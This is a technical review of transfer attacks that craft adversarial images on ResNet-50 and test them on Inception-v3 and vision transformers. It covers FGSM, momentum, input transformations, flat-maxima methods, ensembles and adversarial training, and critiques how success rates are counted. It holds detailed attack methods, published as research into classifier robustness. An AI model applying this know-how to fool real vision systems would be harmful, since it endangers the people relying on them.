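# Transfer of adversarial images between ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and vision transformers, and the effect of adversarial training

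## What a transfer attack is and how its success is counted

An adversarial image is a photograph with small changes, often too faint for a person to notice, that cause an image classifier to label it wrongly. An attacker computes these changes from the weights and gradients of one classifier, called the surrogate. The finished image frequently fools other classifiers too, including ones whose weights the attacker has never seen, and researchers call this transfer. The victim is the classifier that receives the finished image but was not used to craft it. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore doesn't reliably protect it, since an attacker can craft the image on a public classifier and send it to the private one. Published success rates for seemingly identical attacks can differ widely, partly because papers allow different amounts of change and count success in different ways.

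Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described adversarial images and found that they transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed neural networks' vulnerability to these images to their largely linear behaviour. They argued that models trained for the same task learn similar weights and so can be fooled by changes in the same directions. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed transfer between different kinds of model, such as logistic regression and decision trees. They also fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using a substitute model trained with only 800 queries to the target.

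### The task and the three architectures

Most work on transfer between modern classifiers uses a subset of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. The subset was used in an annual contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the classification task, in which models sort photographs from Flickr and other search engines into 1,000 categories, with one correct label per photograph. About 1.28 million images are used for training and 50,000 for validation. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring label is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which none of its five highest-scoring labels is correct. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers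 then retired the classification contest, but the dataset stayed in use as a test bed.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, so that each filter responds to a local pattern wherever the pattern occurs. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had noticed that plain networks became worse when they added layers, even on the training data. Their remedy was the residual block, which computes

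$$y = F(x) + x,$$

where $x$ is the block's input and $F$ a short stack of layers. The block has to learn only a correction to its input, and if no correction is useful the weights in $F$ can shrink towards zero. In ResNet-50 each $F$ has three layers: a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution, and another 1×1 convolution that restores them. The network's top-1 error on the validation set was 22.85%, averaging predictions over ten crops of each image.

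Inception-v3 is also a CNN, but its Inception modules apply filters of several sizes to the same input in parallel and join their outputs, so one layer can pick up both fine and coarser patterns. Large filters take a lot of computation, so Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, replaced each 5×5 filter with two successive layers of 3×3 filters, which takes 28% less computation. In the middle of the network, they used 1×7 filters followed by 7×1 filters. The model takes images of 299×299 pixels, and its top-1 error was 21.2% on a single crop.

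A vision transformer (ViT) uses almost no convolution. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and treat them as a language model treats words. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224×224 image with 16×16 patches gives 196. The model turns each patch into a vector, adds a learned encoding of its position, and puts an extra "class" vector at the front, whose final value it uses to predict the label. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and then a small ordinary network processes each vector separately. Every layer of a CNN has the two-dimensional neighbourhood of pixels built in, whereas a ViT's attention layers span the whole image from the start, and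 the model must learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Transfer between the two architectures is of interest because they might well rely on different features of a photograph.

### Crafting the image

Write $x$ for the photograph, $y$ for its correct label, $s$ for the surrogate and $v$ for the victim. The loss $L(s(x), y)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to label $y$, so it is large when the surrogate is far from the right answer. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value:

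$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, and papers usually write the budget as a fraction of that range. A budget of 4/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 4. Most experiments in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) use 16/255 or less, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 16/255. In *RobustBlack* (2024), Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy use 4/255, the budget of the RobustBench leaderboard for defended models, and object that much of the transfer literature relies on larger budgets.

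An untargeted attack aims at any wrong label. The attacker looks for the permitted image that raises the surrogate's loss on the correct label the most, and succeeds if the victim's answer is wrong:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(s(x'), y), \qquad \text{success if } v(x') \ne y.$$

A targeted attack aims at one wrong label $t$, which the attacker chooses in advance:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(s(x'), t), \qquad \text{success if } v(x') = t.$$

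The targeted goal is much stricter. ImageNet has many similar categories, so an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

The simplest way to pursue the untargeted goal is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(s(x), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether slightly raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the signs and changes every value by the full budget $\varepsilon$. Tiny changes are enough because they add up over many pixels. If a model were a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, FGSM would shift its output by $\varepsilon m n$, and a 224×224 colour image has $n = 150{,}528$ values.

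Real networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original photograph becomes a poor guide as the image moves away from it. The iterated version, I-FGSM, takes small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient each time:

$$x'_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x'_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(s(x'_k), y)\big)\Big\}, \qquad x'_0 = x.$$

The clipping function keeps every pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and between 0 and 255, moving any value outside that range to the nearest limit. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, which gives 5 steps for $\varepsilon = 4$ and 20 for $\varepsilon = 16$. For a targeted attack, the update subtracts the sign of the gradient of $L(s(x'_k), t)$, which moves the image towards the chosen label $t$.

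Take four pixel values, invented gradients and a budget of 4.

| Original value | Gradient at the start | After FGSM | I-FGSM, after one step of 1 | I-FGSM, after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.8 | 124 | 121 | 124 |
| 37 | −0.03 | 33 | 36 | 33 |
| 254 | +0.0004 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The size of the gradient makes no difference, so +0.8 and +0.0004 both move a value up by the same amount. FGSM would take the third value to 258 and the fourth to −2, and clipping returns them to 255 and 0. The last column assumes that the gradients keep their signs for four steps, so I-FGSM reaches the same image as FGSM. If the gradient for the second value turns positive at the fifth step while the others keep their signs, the second value goes back up to 34. Iteration makes corrections like this possible. The first value would go to 125, which is 5 away from the original,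 so clipping holds it at 124.

Many papers call the same procedure projected gradient descent (PGD), often starting from a random point inside the budget. Fitting the image more closely to the surrogate does not guarantee that it will transfer, so later attacks add momentum and other techniques to improve transfer.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single objective:

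$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner step, the training program holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss on each training image the most, usually with a few steps of PGD. In the outer step, it holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them, using the correct labels. It then attacks the updated model, since the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

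The $\varepsilon$ in this objective is the training budget, which can differ from the budget of a later attack. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss small, no perturbation within the training budget could fool the model on those images. Larger perturbations might, so an attack at 16/255 could still fool a model trained with a budget of 4/255.

Maximising the loss exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so the promise depends on how close PGD comes to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images from two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). The losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but granted that isolated perturbations with higher loss might exist.

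Training recipes differ in how thoroughly they carry out the inner step. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single FGSM step and given equal weight to the clean and the perturbed image. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used free adversarial training, a variant that needs less computation. It goes over each batch of images several times and uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbations and the weights. Models described as "adversarially trained" can therefore differ considerably in strength. They also tend to make more mistakes on unperturbed images than standard models do, which complicates counting successful attacks.

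### Four ways to count success

The commonest measure for untargeted attacks is the error on adversarial images, the share that the victim labels wrongly. Wang and colleagues define attack success rate in this way:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x' \in A} \mathbb{1}\big[v(x') \ne y\big],$$

where $A$ is the set of adversarial images and the bracket counts 1 for each wrong answer. The formula is simple, but it credits the attack with every image that the victim would have got wrong anyway. An attack that changed nothing at all would score the victim's clean error, its error on unperturbed images.

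Djilani and colleagues count changed predictions instead:

$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[v(x') \ne v(x)]\big].$$

They chose this measure because models differ in clean performance, which would otherwise affect the comparison. An attack that changes no predictions scores zero. But the measure also counts a change from one wrong label to another as a success, and even a change from a wrong label to the right one. Papernot and colleagues also define transferability by a changed prediction in their formula, although they describe their experimental rates as the share of samples misclassified.

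Remaining accuracy is the share of adversarial images that the victim still labels correctly. It equals 100% minus the error on adversarial images, so it has the same defect. Awad and colleagues report remaining accuracy, so a low number in their results means a strong attack. Robust accuracy is instead the share of images on which a model withstands every perturbation within the budget. The remaining accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and for a transfer attack the limit is usually loose because the attack is made without the victim's gradients.

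Excess error is the error on adversarial images minus the clean error:

$$\text{excess error} = \Pr[v(x') \ne y] - \Pr[v(x) \ne y].$$

It is the net amount of error that the attack added, in percentage points.

An invented example with two victim models, each tested on 1,000 photographs, shows how far these measures can diverge. Victim A mislabels 400 photographs before any attack. The attack makes it mislabel 30 of the 600 it had labeled correctly, happens to correct 10 of its mistakes, and changes 50 others from one wrong label to another. Victim B mislabels 200 photographs before the attack. The attack makes it mislabel 230 of the 800 it had labeled correctly, corrects 10 mistakes, and changes 60 others from one wrong label to another. Both victims end up with 420 mistakes.

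| Measure | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 40% | 20% |
| Error on adversarial images | 42% | 42% |
| Remaining accuracy | 58% | 58% |
| Changed prediction | 9% | 30% |
| Excess error | 2 points | 22 points |
| Share of correct answers broken | 5% | 29% |

A paper that reports "42% attack success" for both victims is correct by its own measure, but a reader will probably think the attack fools victim A almost half the time, when that model still correctly classifies 95% of the images it got right before the attack. The risk of misreading is greatest for adversarially trained victims, whose clean error tends to be high. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the success rate against one such victim is close to 40% under both weak and fairly strong attacks.

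The correction requires only the victim's clean error on the same images. In the 2013 experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, one small network mislabelled 2.1% of clean handwritten digits and 5.9% of digits altered to fool a second network trained on separate data, an excess of 3.8 points. Random noise of about the same size gave an error of 2.4%. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1, measured as a root mean square on pixel values from 0 to 1, the error rose to 43%, an excess of about 41 points, while random noise of the larger size gave only 2.7%. The comparison with noise shows that the direction of the perturbations caused most of the extra errors. The excess also depended heavily on their size, so a success rate means little without the perturbation budget, the maximum size allowed.

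Experimenters can avoid correcting for clean error by keeping only photographs that the victim labels correctly before the attack. Clean error is then zero, so error on adversarial images, changed prediction and excess error are all equal. The selection has to use the victim's own predictions, because the victim may mislabel some photographs that the surrogate labels correctly. Targeted attacks hardly need the correction, because with 1,000 labels available, a victim that mislabels a clean photograph will seldom assign it the attacker's target label unless that label is closely related to the true one.

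## How an image crafted on ResNet-50 is made to fool other models

I-FGSM, which changes an image in repeated small steps that follow the sign of the gradient, nearly always fools the classifier it is run on, but most of its images don't fool other classifiers. Most attacks designed for transfer keep this loop and change the gradient used in each step. More than a hundred such attacks exist. Researchers tested them on different target models and against different competing attacks, which made the published success rates hard to compare.

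### A common test

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues ran dozens of these attacks under the same conditions. They resized 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs to 224×224 pixels and, unless an attack required otherwise, crafted the adversarial images on ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, in ten steps of 1.6/255. They tested the images on seven undefended models, of which three were CNNs (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four were transformer-based (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). Other parts of the benchmark cover images crafted on a ViT, targeted attacks, and defended models, one of them adversarially trained. An attack's success rate is the tested model's error rate on the adversarial images, which includes images the model would have misclassified without the attack.

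The benchmark paper doesn't report clean error, the models' error rate on unaltered images, but a second study helps to estimate it. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the same surrogate, budget and number of steps. Two rows of its results match the benchmark's to the last digit, so it probably attacked the same models. In that study, AutoAttack left ViT with an error of only 3.0%. Attacks seldom correct a model's mistakes, so ViT's clean error was probably not much above 3%. The same reasoning gives a looser upper limit of about 14% for Inception-v3. Correcting for clean error matters mainly for low attack success rates.

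### Why plain iteration overfits

In the benchmark, I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of the photographs, Inception-v3 on 17.7% and ViT on 7.5%. FGSM, which takes a single step of the full budget, fooled them on 49.2%, 32.8% and 11.9%. Iteration doubled success on ResNet-50 but nearly halved it on Inception-v3. When Tao and colleagues varied the number of steps, success on Inception-v3 peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with twenty.

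The usual explanation for poor transfer is overfitting to the surrogate. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an image that fits one surrogate too closely does badly on other models, just as a model that fits its training photographs too closely does badly on new ones. Some pixel changes raise the surrogate's loss because they damage evidence that other classifiers also use, such as the outline of an animal. Others work only because of peculiarities of the surrogate's weights. The gradient combines both kinds of change, and I-FGSM follows it without separating them.

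Tao and colleagues put part of the blame on the step size. For pixel value $i$ with gradient $g_i$, the signed step equals an ordinary gradient step with a peculiar length:

$$\alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\, g_i.$$

As the image nears a maximum of the loss, $g_i$ shrinks towards zero and the factor $\alpha/|g_i|$ grows, so the attack overshoots and oscillates. To counter this, MDCS never lets the factor increase from one step to the next. The momentum version provably converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps if the loss is concave within the budget, which is a strong assumption for a deep network. In tests, MDCS raised the momentum attack's success rate from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception-v3 but only from 12.5% to 13.4% on ViT. Unstable steps can therefore explain only a small part of the failure to transfer.

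The step size may explain another part. These attacks usually set $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, so a pixel value changes by the full budget $\varepsilon$ only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the signs were random, the average change would be half the budget after two steps but only 18% after twenty. Real gradient signs are less random than that, but when steps partly cancel, the perturbation is smaller than the budget allows.

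### Momentum and variance tuning

MI-FGSM, the attack that won both the untargeted and the targeted track of a 2017 competition, adds momentum. It keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of the sum:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(s(x'_k), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(s(x'_k), y)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x'_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{k+1})\big\}.$$

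Dividing by the sum of the absolute gradient entries gives each step's gradient the same total weight, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Experimenters usually choose $\mu = 1, which keeps old gradients at full weight. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over four steps are +3, +2, −1 and +2. I-FGSM moves the value up, up, down and up, a net change of two steps. The running sums are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so MI-FGSM moves it up all four times. The momentum keeps a brief reversal, which may come from a quirk of the surrogate at one point, from changing the direction.

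Adding momentum, as MI-FGSM does, raised the success rate in the benchmark to 37.4% on Inception-v3 and 14.5% on ViT. It requires no additional gradient computations. Wang and colleagues used MI-FGSM as the base for most attacks that change something other than the gradient rule.

Momentum averages over the path that the image has already taken. Variance tuning also averages over points that the image never visits. It samples random neighbours of the current image and measures how far their mean gradient differs from the gradient at the image itself:

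$$V(x'_k) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\nabla L(s(u), y)\big] - \nabla L(s(x'_k), y),$$

where $u$ ranges over the neighbourhood. VMI-FGSM adds $V$ to the gradient before putting it into the momentum formula. In the benchmark's notation the gradient at $x'_k$ then cancels out, and the attack follows the mean gradient of the neighbourhood. A direction that raises the loss at one exact point and not around it will contribute little to that mean. Success rose to 57.3% on Inception-v3 and 31.9% on ViT. The price is one gradient computation for each neighbour, and a typical setting uses 20 neighbours at every step.

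### Transforming the photograph

Another way to vary the gradient is to alter the photograph before the surrogate classifies it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives a general form for such attacks:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(s(T(x+\delta)), y)\big],$$

where $T$ is a random transformation that leaves the object recognisable. The attacker still submits the untransformed image $x + \delta$. The transformations serve only to find a perturbation that works on many versions of the photograph, on the assumption that it will then depend less on how one network processes one exact arrangement of pixels.

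The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) resizes the image to a random size and pads it back to a fixed one, commonly with probability one half at each step. It reached 57.1% on Inception-v3 and 27.5% on ViT, close to VMI-FGSM, with only one gradient per step. Results depend heavily on the transformation. Optimising the perturbation over shifted copies of the image reached 38.9% and 15.3%, hardly better than momentum alone, while cutting the image into blocks, then shuffling and rotating them, reached 90.8% and 54.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that local changes generally help more than changes to the whole image, and that combinations help more than single transformations.

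The number of possible combinations is large, and the best one may change while the attack runs. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduces L2T, an attack that searches for good combinations as it runs. L2T keeps a probability for each operation in a pool. At every step it samples several sequences of operations, applies them to the current image, and uses the resulting gradients to update the perturbation. It then adjusts the probabilities with a one-step approximation, because finding the best ones exactly would require solving a second optimisation problem inside the first. L2T scored 90.7% on Inception-v3, about the same as shuffling blocks, and 63.2% on ViT, nine points higher than shuffling blocks.

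### Integrated gradients

When a classifier is very confident, its output barely responds to small changes, and the gradient at the photograph is a poor measure of which pixels matter. Integrated gradients, a technique for explaining predictions, get round this by collecting gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $b$, such as a black one, to the image itself. For a model output $F$ and pixel value $i$,

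$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + a(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da.$$

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a few points on the path. The values for all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(b)$, the difference between the model's output on the photograph and on the baseline.

MIG replaces the ordinary gradients in the momentum update with integrated gradients. Its success rate was 52.1% on Inception-v3 and 24.8% on ViT, a little below DIM. A later version, MuMoDIG, uses several baselines and forces each integration path to change the pixel values in only one direction, and it reached 79.9% and 45.4% on the same two models.

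### Flat maxima

If the victim's loss resembles the surrogate's but its peaks are slightly displaced, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may lie in a valley of the victim's. An image in the middle of a broad plateau is likely to keep a high loss on both. Several attacks therefore search for images surrounded by a region of high loss.

PGN does this by penalising steepness:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(s(x'), y) - \lambda \,\|\nabla L(s(x'), y)\|.$$

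Following the gradient of the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, and for a 224×224 image these form a matrix with more than 22 billion entries. PGN compares two ordinary gradients instead. Let $g$ be the gradient at $x'$. The program takes a short step of length $h$ downhill, to $x^* = x' - h\,g/\|g\|$, and computes the gradient $g^*$ there. The difference $(g^* - g)/h$ approximates the missing second-derivative term, so the update direction becomes

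$$g + \lambda\,\frac{g^* - g}{h} = (1-\beta)\,g + \beta\, g^*, \qquad \beta = \lambda/h.$$

With the common setting $\beta = 0.5$, this is the average of the two gradients. PGN repeats the calculation at random neighbours of the current image, typically 20, and averages the results. It scored 85.5% on Inception-v3 and 50.1% on ViT.

MEF states the same aim as a max-min problem. In its simplest form,

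$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{u \in N(x')} L(s(u), y),$$

where $N(x')$ is a neighbourhood of the image. The inner search looks for the neighbours on which the attack works worst, and the outer step moves the image so as to raise the loss there. Solving the inner problem from scratch each time would be expensive, so MEF samples neighbours and reuses gradients from the outer step to steer them towards low loss. It reached 91.4% and 68.4%, the best results among the benchmark's gradient-based attacks.

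PGN's success probably comes more from averaging gradients over neighbours than from its gradient-norm penalty, which is meant to favour flat regions. An attack called GNP also penalises the gradient norm with a finite difference, but it scored only 45.8% on Inception-v3 and 16.9% on ViT, a modest gain over momentum. GRA has no explicit penalty on steepness. It averages the gradients of sampled neighbours and shrinks the step where the signs keep flipping, and it scored 81.9% and 46.3%, nearly as much as PGN.

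### Random operators and perturbations

OPS, the attack of Guo and colleagues, combines random transformations with random neighbours. At each step the program draws $N_e$ random perturbations $\delta$ and, for each of them, $N_p$ random operators. An operator is a chain of one to four simple transformations, such as rescaling, resizing with padding, and the usual augmentations from model training. The perturbations can be up to three times as large as the attack's own budget. The program then averages all the gradients, including the one at the unaltered image:

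$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N_e N_p + 1}\Big[\nabla L(s(x'_k), y) + \sum_{\delta}\sum_{\text{op}} \nabla L\big(s(\text{op}(x'_k + \delta)), y\big)\Big].$$

OPS feeds $\bar g$ into the momentum update of MI-FGSM. In the benchmark, it fooled Inception-v3 on 98.7% of the photographs and ViT on 90.6%.

Measured results support OPS, but the theoretical argument that Guo and colleagues give for it, about the space of all possible classifiers, has a gap. They treat the surrogate preceded by a transformation as a new classifier, $s(\text{op}(x + \delta))$, so averaging over transformations amounts to attacking many models close to the surrogate. They then argue that the victim is also close to the surrogate. But they define the distance between two classifiers as the difference in their average loss on ordinary data, so two models with the same average loss are at distance zero even if they misclassify entirely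 different photographs. The argument shows that good classifiers are close in this very weak sense, which does not imply that the same perturbation will fool them.

### Ensembles of surrogates

Random transformations only imitate a variety of models, whereas an ensemble attack uses several real ones. It can average their losses,

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(s_i(x'), y),$$

or average their logits $z_i$, the raw scores from which each model computes its probabilities, and take the loss of the average:

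$$\max_{x'} \; L\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i(x'),\, y\Big).$$

Wang and colleagues crafted images on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together. Because Inception-v3 was one of the surrogates, its 99.5% is not a transfer result. On ViT the basic ensemble scored 32.2%, more than twice the 14.5% of MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. But that is no better than VMI-FGSM on one surrogate and far below the 68.4% of MEF and the 90.6% of OPS, so adding three CNNs did not make up for a weaker way of computing the gradient. SVRE and AdaEA, which weight the models in more sophisticated ways, scored 31.5% and 32.1%.

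Much larger ensembles do better. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assembled 20 pre-trained CNNs and attacked ViT-B, the base-size ViT, with the same budget and number of steps. It kept only photographs that all its models classified correctly, so the error rate before the attack is zero.

| Surrogates at each step | MI-FGSM on ViT-B | PGN on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
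| The same 4 CNNs throughout | 54.7% | 87.4% |
| 4 CNNs, drawn afresh from 20 | 77.3% | 92.3% |
| All 20 CNNs | 85.5% | 95.6% |

Drawing four different models at each step takes the same amount of computation as using four fixed ones, and it raised MI-FGSM's success rate by almost 23 points. It also succeeded more often and took less time than the more elaborate weighting schemes. Crafting 1,000 images took 5.9 minutes. SVRE took 36.8 minutes and reached 64.7% success on ViT-B, while AdaEA took 88.7 minutes and reached 56.6%.

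Four fixed CNNs did much better here than in the benchmark (54.7% against 32.2%), possibly because of the choice of models. When Yang and colleagues built ensembles from a single family, four VGG networks reached 45.4% on ViT-B and four DenseNets reached 58.3%. A mixture of four families reached 59.2%. An attacker who has only CNNs can therefore fool a transformer, provided they have enough of them. A better gradient rule is a strong alternative to adding models, since PGN with four fixed models slightly outperformed MI-FGSM with all 20. But with 20 neighbours and two gradients for each, PGN needs about 160 gradient computations per step on four models, while MI-FGSM needs 20 on 20 models.

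### How far the gap between Inception-v3 and ViT closes

The table lists the benchmark's results for images crafted on ResNet-50 alone, in order of success on ViT.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ViT | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.7% | 7.5% | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| FGSM | 32.8% | 11.9% | 20.9 | 2.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4% | 14.5% | 22.9 | 2.6 |
| MIG | 52.1% | 24.8% | 27.3 | 2.1 |
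| DIM | 57.1% | 27.5% | 29.6 | 2.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 57.3% | 31.9% | 25.4 | 1.8 |
| PGN | 85.5% | 50.1% | 35.4 | 1.7 |
| L2T | 90.7% | 63.2% | 27.5 | 1.4 |
| MEF | 91.4% | 68.4% | 23.0 | 1.3 |
| OPS | 98.7% | 90.6% | 8.1 | 1.1 |

As the attacks improve, the ratio of the success rate on Inception-v3 to that on ViT falls from more than two to almost one. The difference between the rates, however, rises unevenly from 10.2 percentage points for I-FGSM to 35.4 for PGN, then falls as success on Inception-v3 passes 90% and has little room left to rise. ViT is still harder to fool after OPS, when it correctly labels 9.4% of the images, about seven times as many as Inception-v3 (1.3%).

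The ceiling at 100% cannot be the whole explanation, because some attacks fool CNNs almost every time but still fail on many images against ViT. LTP trains a network to generate perturbations that distort a classifier's internal features. It fooled Inception-v3 on 98.8% of the photographs, as often as OPS, but ViT on only 53.5%. CDTP, a similar generator, reached 95.9% on Inception-v3 and 38.3% on ViT. OPS therefore finds perturbations that are less specific to CNNs than those from LTP and CDTP. Fine-tuning the surrogate can have a similar effect. DRA trains the surrogate further so that its gradients follow the distribution of natural images more closely, and it reached 95.0% on Inception-v3 and 75.3% on ViT.

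Later work in 2026 refines existing attacks. Tao and colleagues added decaying steps to OPS, which in their own tests raised its success rate from 98.2% to 99.1% on Inception-v3 and from 88.8% to 89.3% on ViT. The same change lowered MEF's success on ViT from 65.3% to 58.7%, so it does not reliably help. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) introduces MABT, which adds two-level optimisation to existing attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised the average success of one attack from 15.2% to 52.5% and of another from 16.7% to 35.1%. These averages come from a different set of tests, so they cannot be used to rank MABT against OPS.

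### How solid the OPS result is

The 90.6% cannot be confirmed directly from the original OPS paper, because Guo and colleagues crafted their images on ResNet-18, a smaller model in the same family as ResNet-50. They used the same budget of 16/255 and ten steps, with 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set. Success on ViT depended strongly on the number of gradient computations for each image, which is $T(N_pN_e + 1)$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

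| $N_p$ and $N_e$ | Gradient computations per image | Success on ViT, from ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (default) | 260 | 58.7% |
| 10 and 10 | 1,010 | 71.2% |
| 30 and 30 | 9,010 | 76.3% |

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM need ten. At its default setting, OPS was only 2.6 points ahead of the next-best attack in that comparison, DeCoWA, which warps the photograph. OPS had its large leads at settings that required more computation, and the gains levelled off at around 20 samples of each kind. When computing time was very limited, DIM did better than OPS, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small chance that OPS will draw DIM's own operation when it takes few samples.

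The settings of individual attacks are in the benchmark's published code, not in the paper. OPS leads DeCoWA by 31 points on ViT in the benchmark, much more than at the default setting in the original study. A setting that uses more computation could explain much of that difference. The change of surrogate may account for some of it, since most attacks did better from ResNet-50 in the benchmark than from ResNet-18 in the original study. L2T, for example, scored 63.2% on ViT in the benchmark, up from 51.6% in the original study.

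The 88.8% that Tao and colleagues measured is only a partly independent confirmation. The rows that match the benchmark exactly include DIM, which draws random numbers, so two separate runs of it would be unlikely to agree to the last digit on seven models.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports lower success rates on a stricter test, which used images crafted on ResNet-50 from 500 photographs that every model in the comparison labelled correctly. At 16/255, plain PGD fooled ViT-B on 3.0% of them, MEF on 33.8% and OPS on 65.0%. The corresponding benchmark figures are 7.5% (for I-FGSM instead of PGD), 68.4% and 90.6%. Excluding photographs that ViT-B mislabels even without an attack would explain only a few points of the difference. The selection may explain more, since photographs that every model labels correctly tend to be easy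 ones, which classifiers get right by a wide margin. Different versions of the models could also contribute. The three attacks rank in the same order in both studies, but the success rates of MEF and OPS on ViT are uncertain by 25 points or more.

### Warnings about comparing attacks

Wang and colleagues found that some methods had looked better than they were because they were compared with weak baselines. Several gradient-based attacks that appeared after VMI-FGSM do not match it. AI-FGTM, for instance, scored 33.0% on Inception-v3 and 13.2% on ViT, below even the plain momentum attack, MI-FGSM, which scored 37.4% and 14.5%. Some transformation attacks also add little to the attack they build on. Adding MaskBlock to MI-FGSM raised its scores only to 41.9% and 17.0%. Several transformation attacks had been compared with gradient-based attacks, which are generally weaker. Since attacks from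 different categories can often be combined, Wang and colleagues recommend comparing each attack within its own category and testing separately how well it works with others.

The name "ResNet-50" can refer to different sets of weights. Torchvision, a widely used software library, has updated its ResNet weights. The newer ones were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and Wang and colleagues recommend them. The same attack can have a different success rate with the old weights, whether ResNet-50 is the surrogate or the victim.

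Some studies also test images that no attacker could send as ordinary image files, because attacks compute fractional pixel values and these files store whole numbers. Rounding can change each value by up to half a level, which is about 3% of a 16/255 budget but 12.5% of a 4/255 budget. JPEG compression alters the pixels further. The benchmark recommends saving the images as PNG or JPG files before testing them.

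Some attacks need hundreds of times more computation than others, but most rankings ignore this. Wang and colleagues ask future studies to report computation, but their own tables list only success rates. The tables therefore don't show how much of the gap between MI-FGSM and OPS an attacker could close by using the same amount of computation on a simpler method. The ResNet-18 results suggest that extra computation helps OPS considerably but doesn't explain its whole advantage, since even the default setting beat L2T by seven points on ViT.

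### The same attacks at a smaller budget

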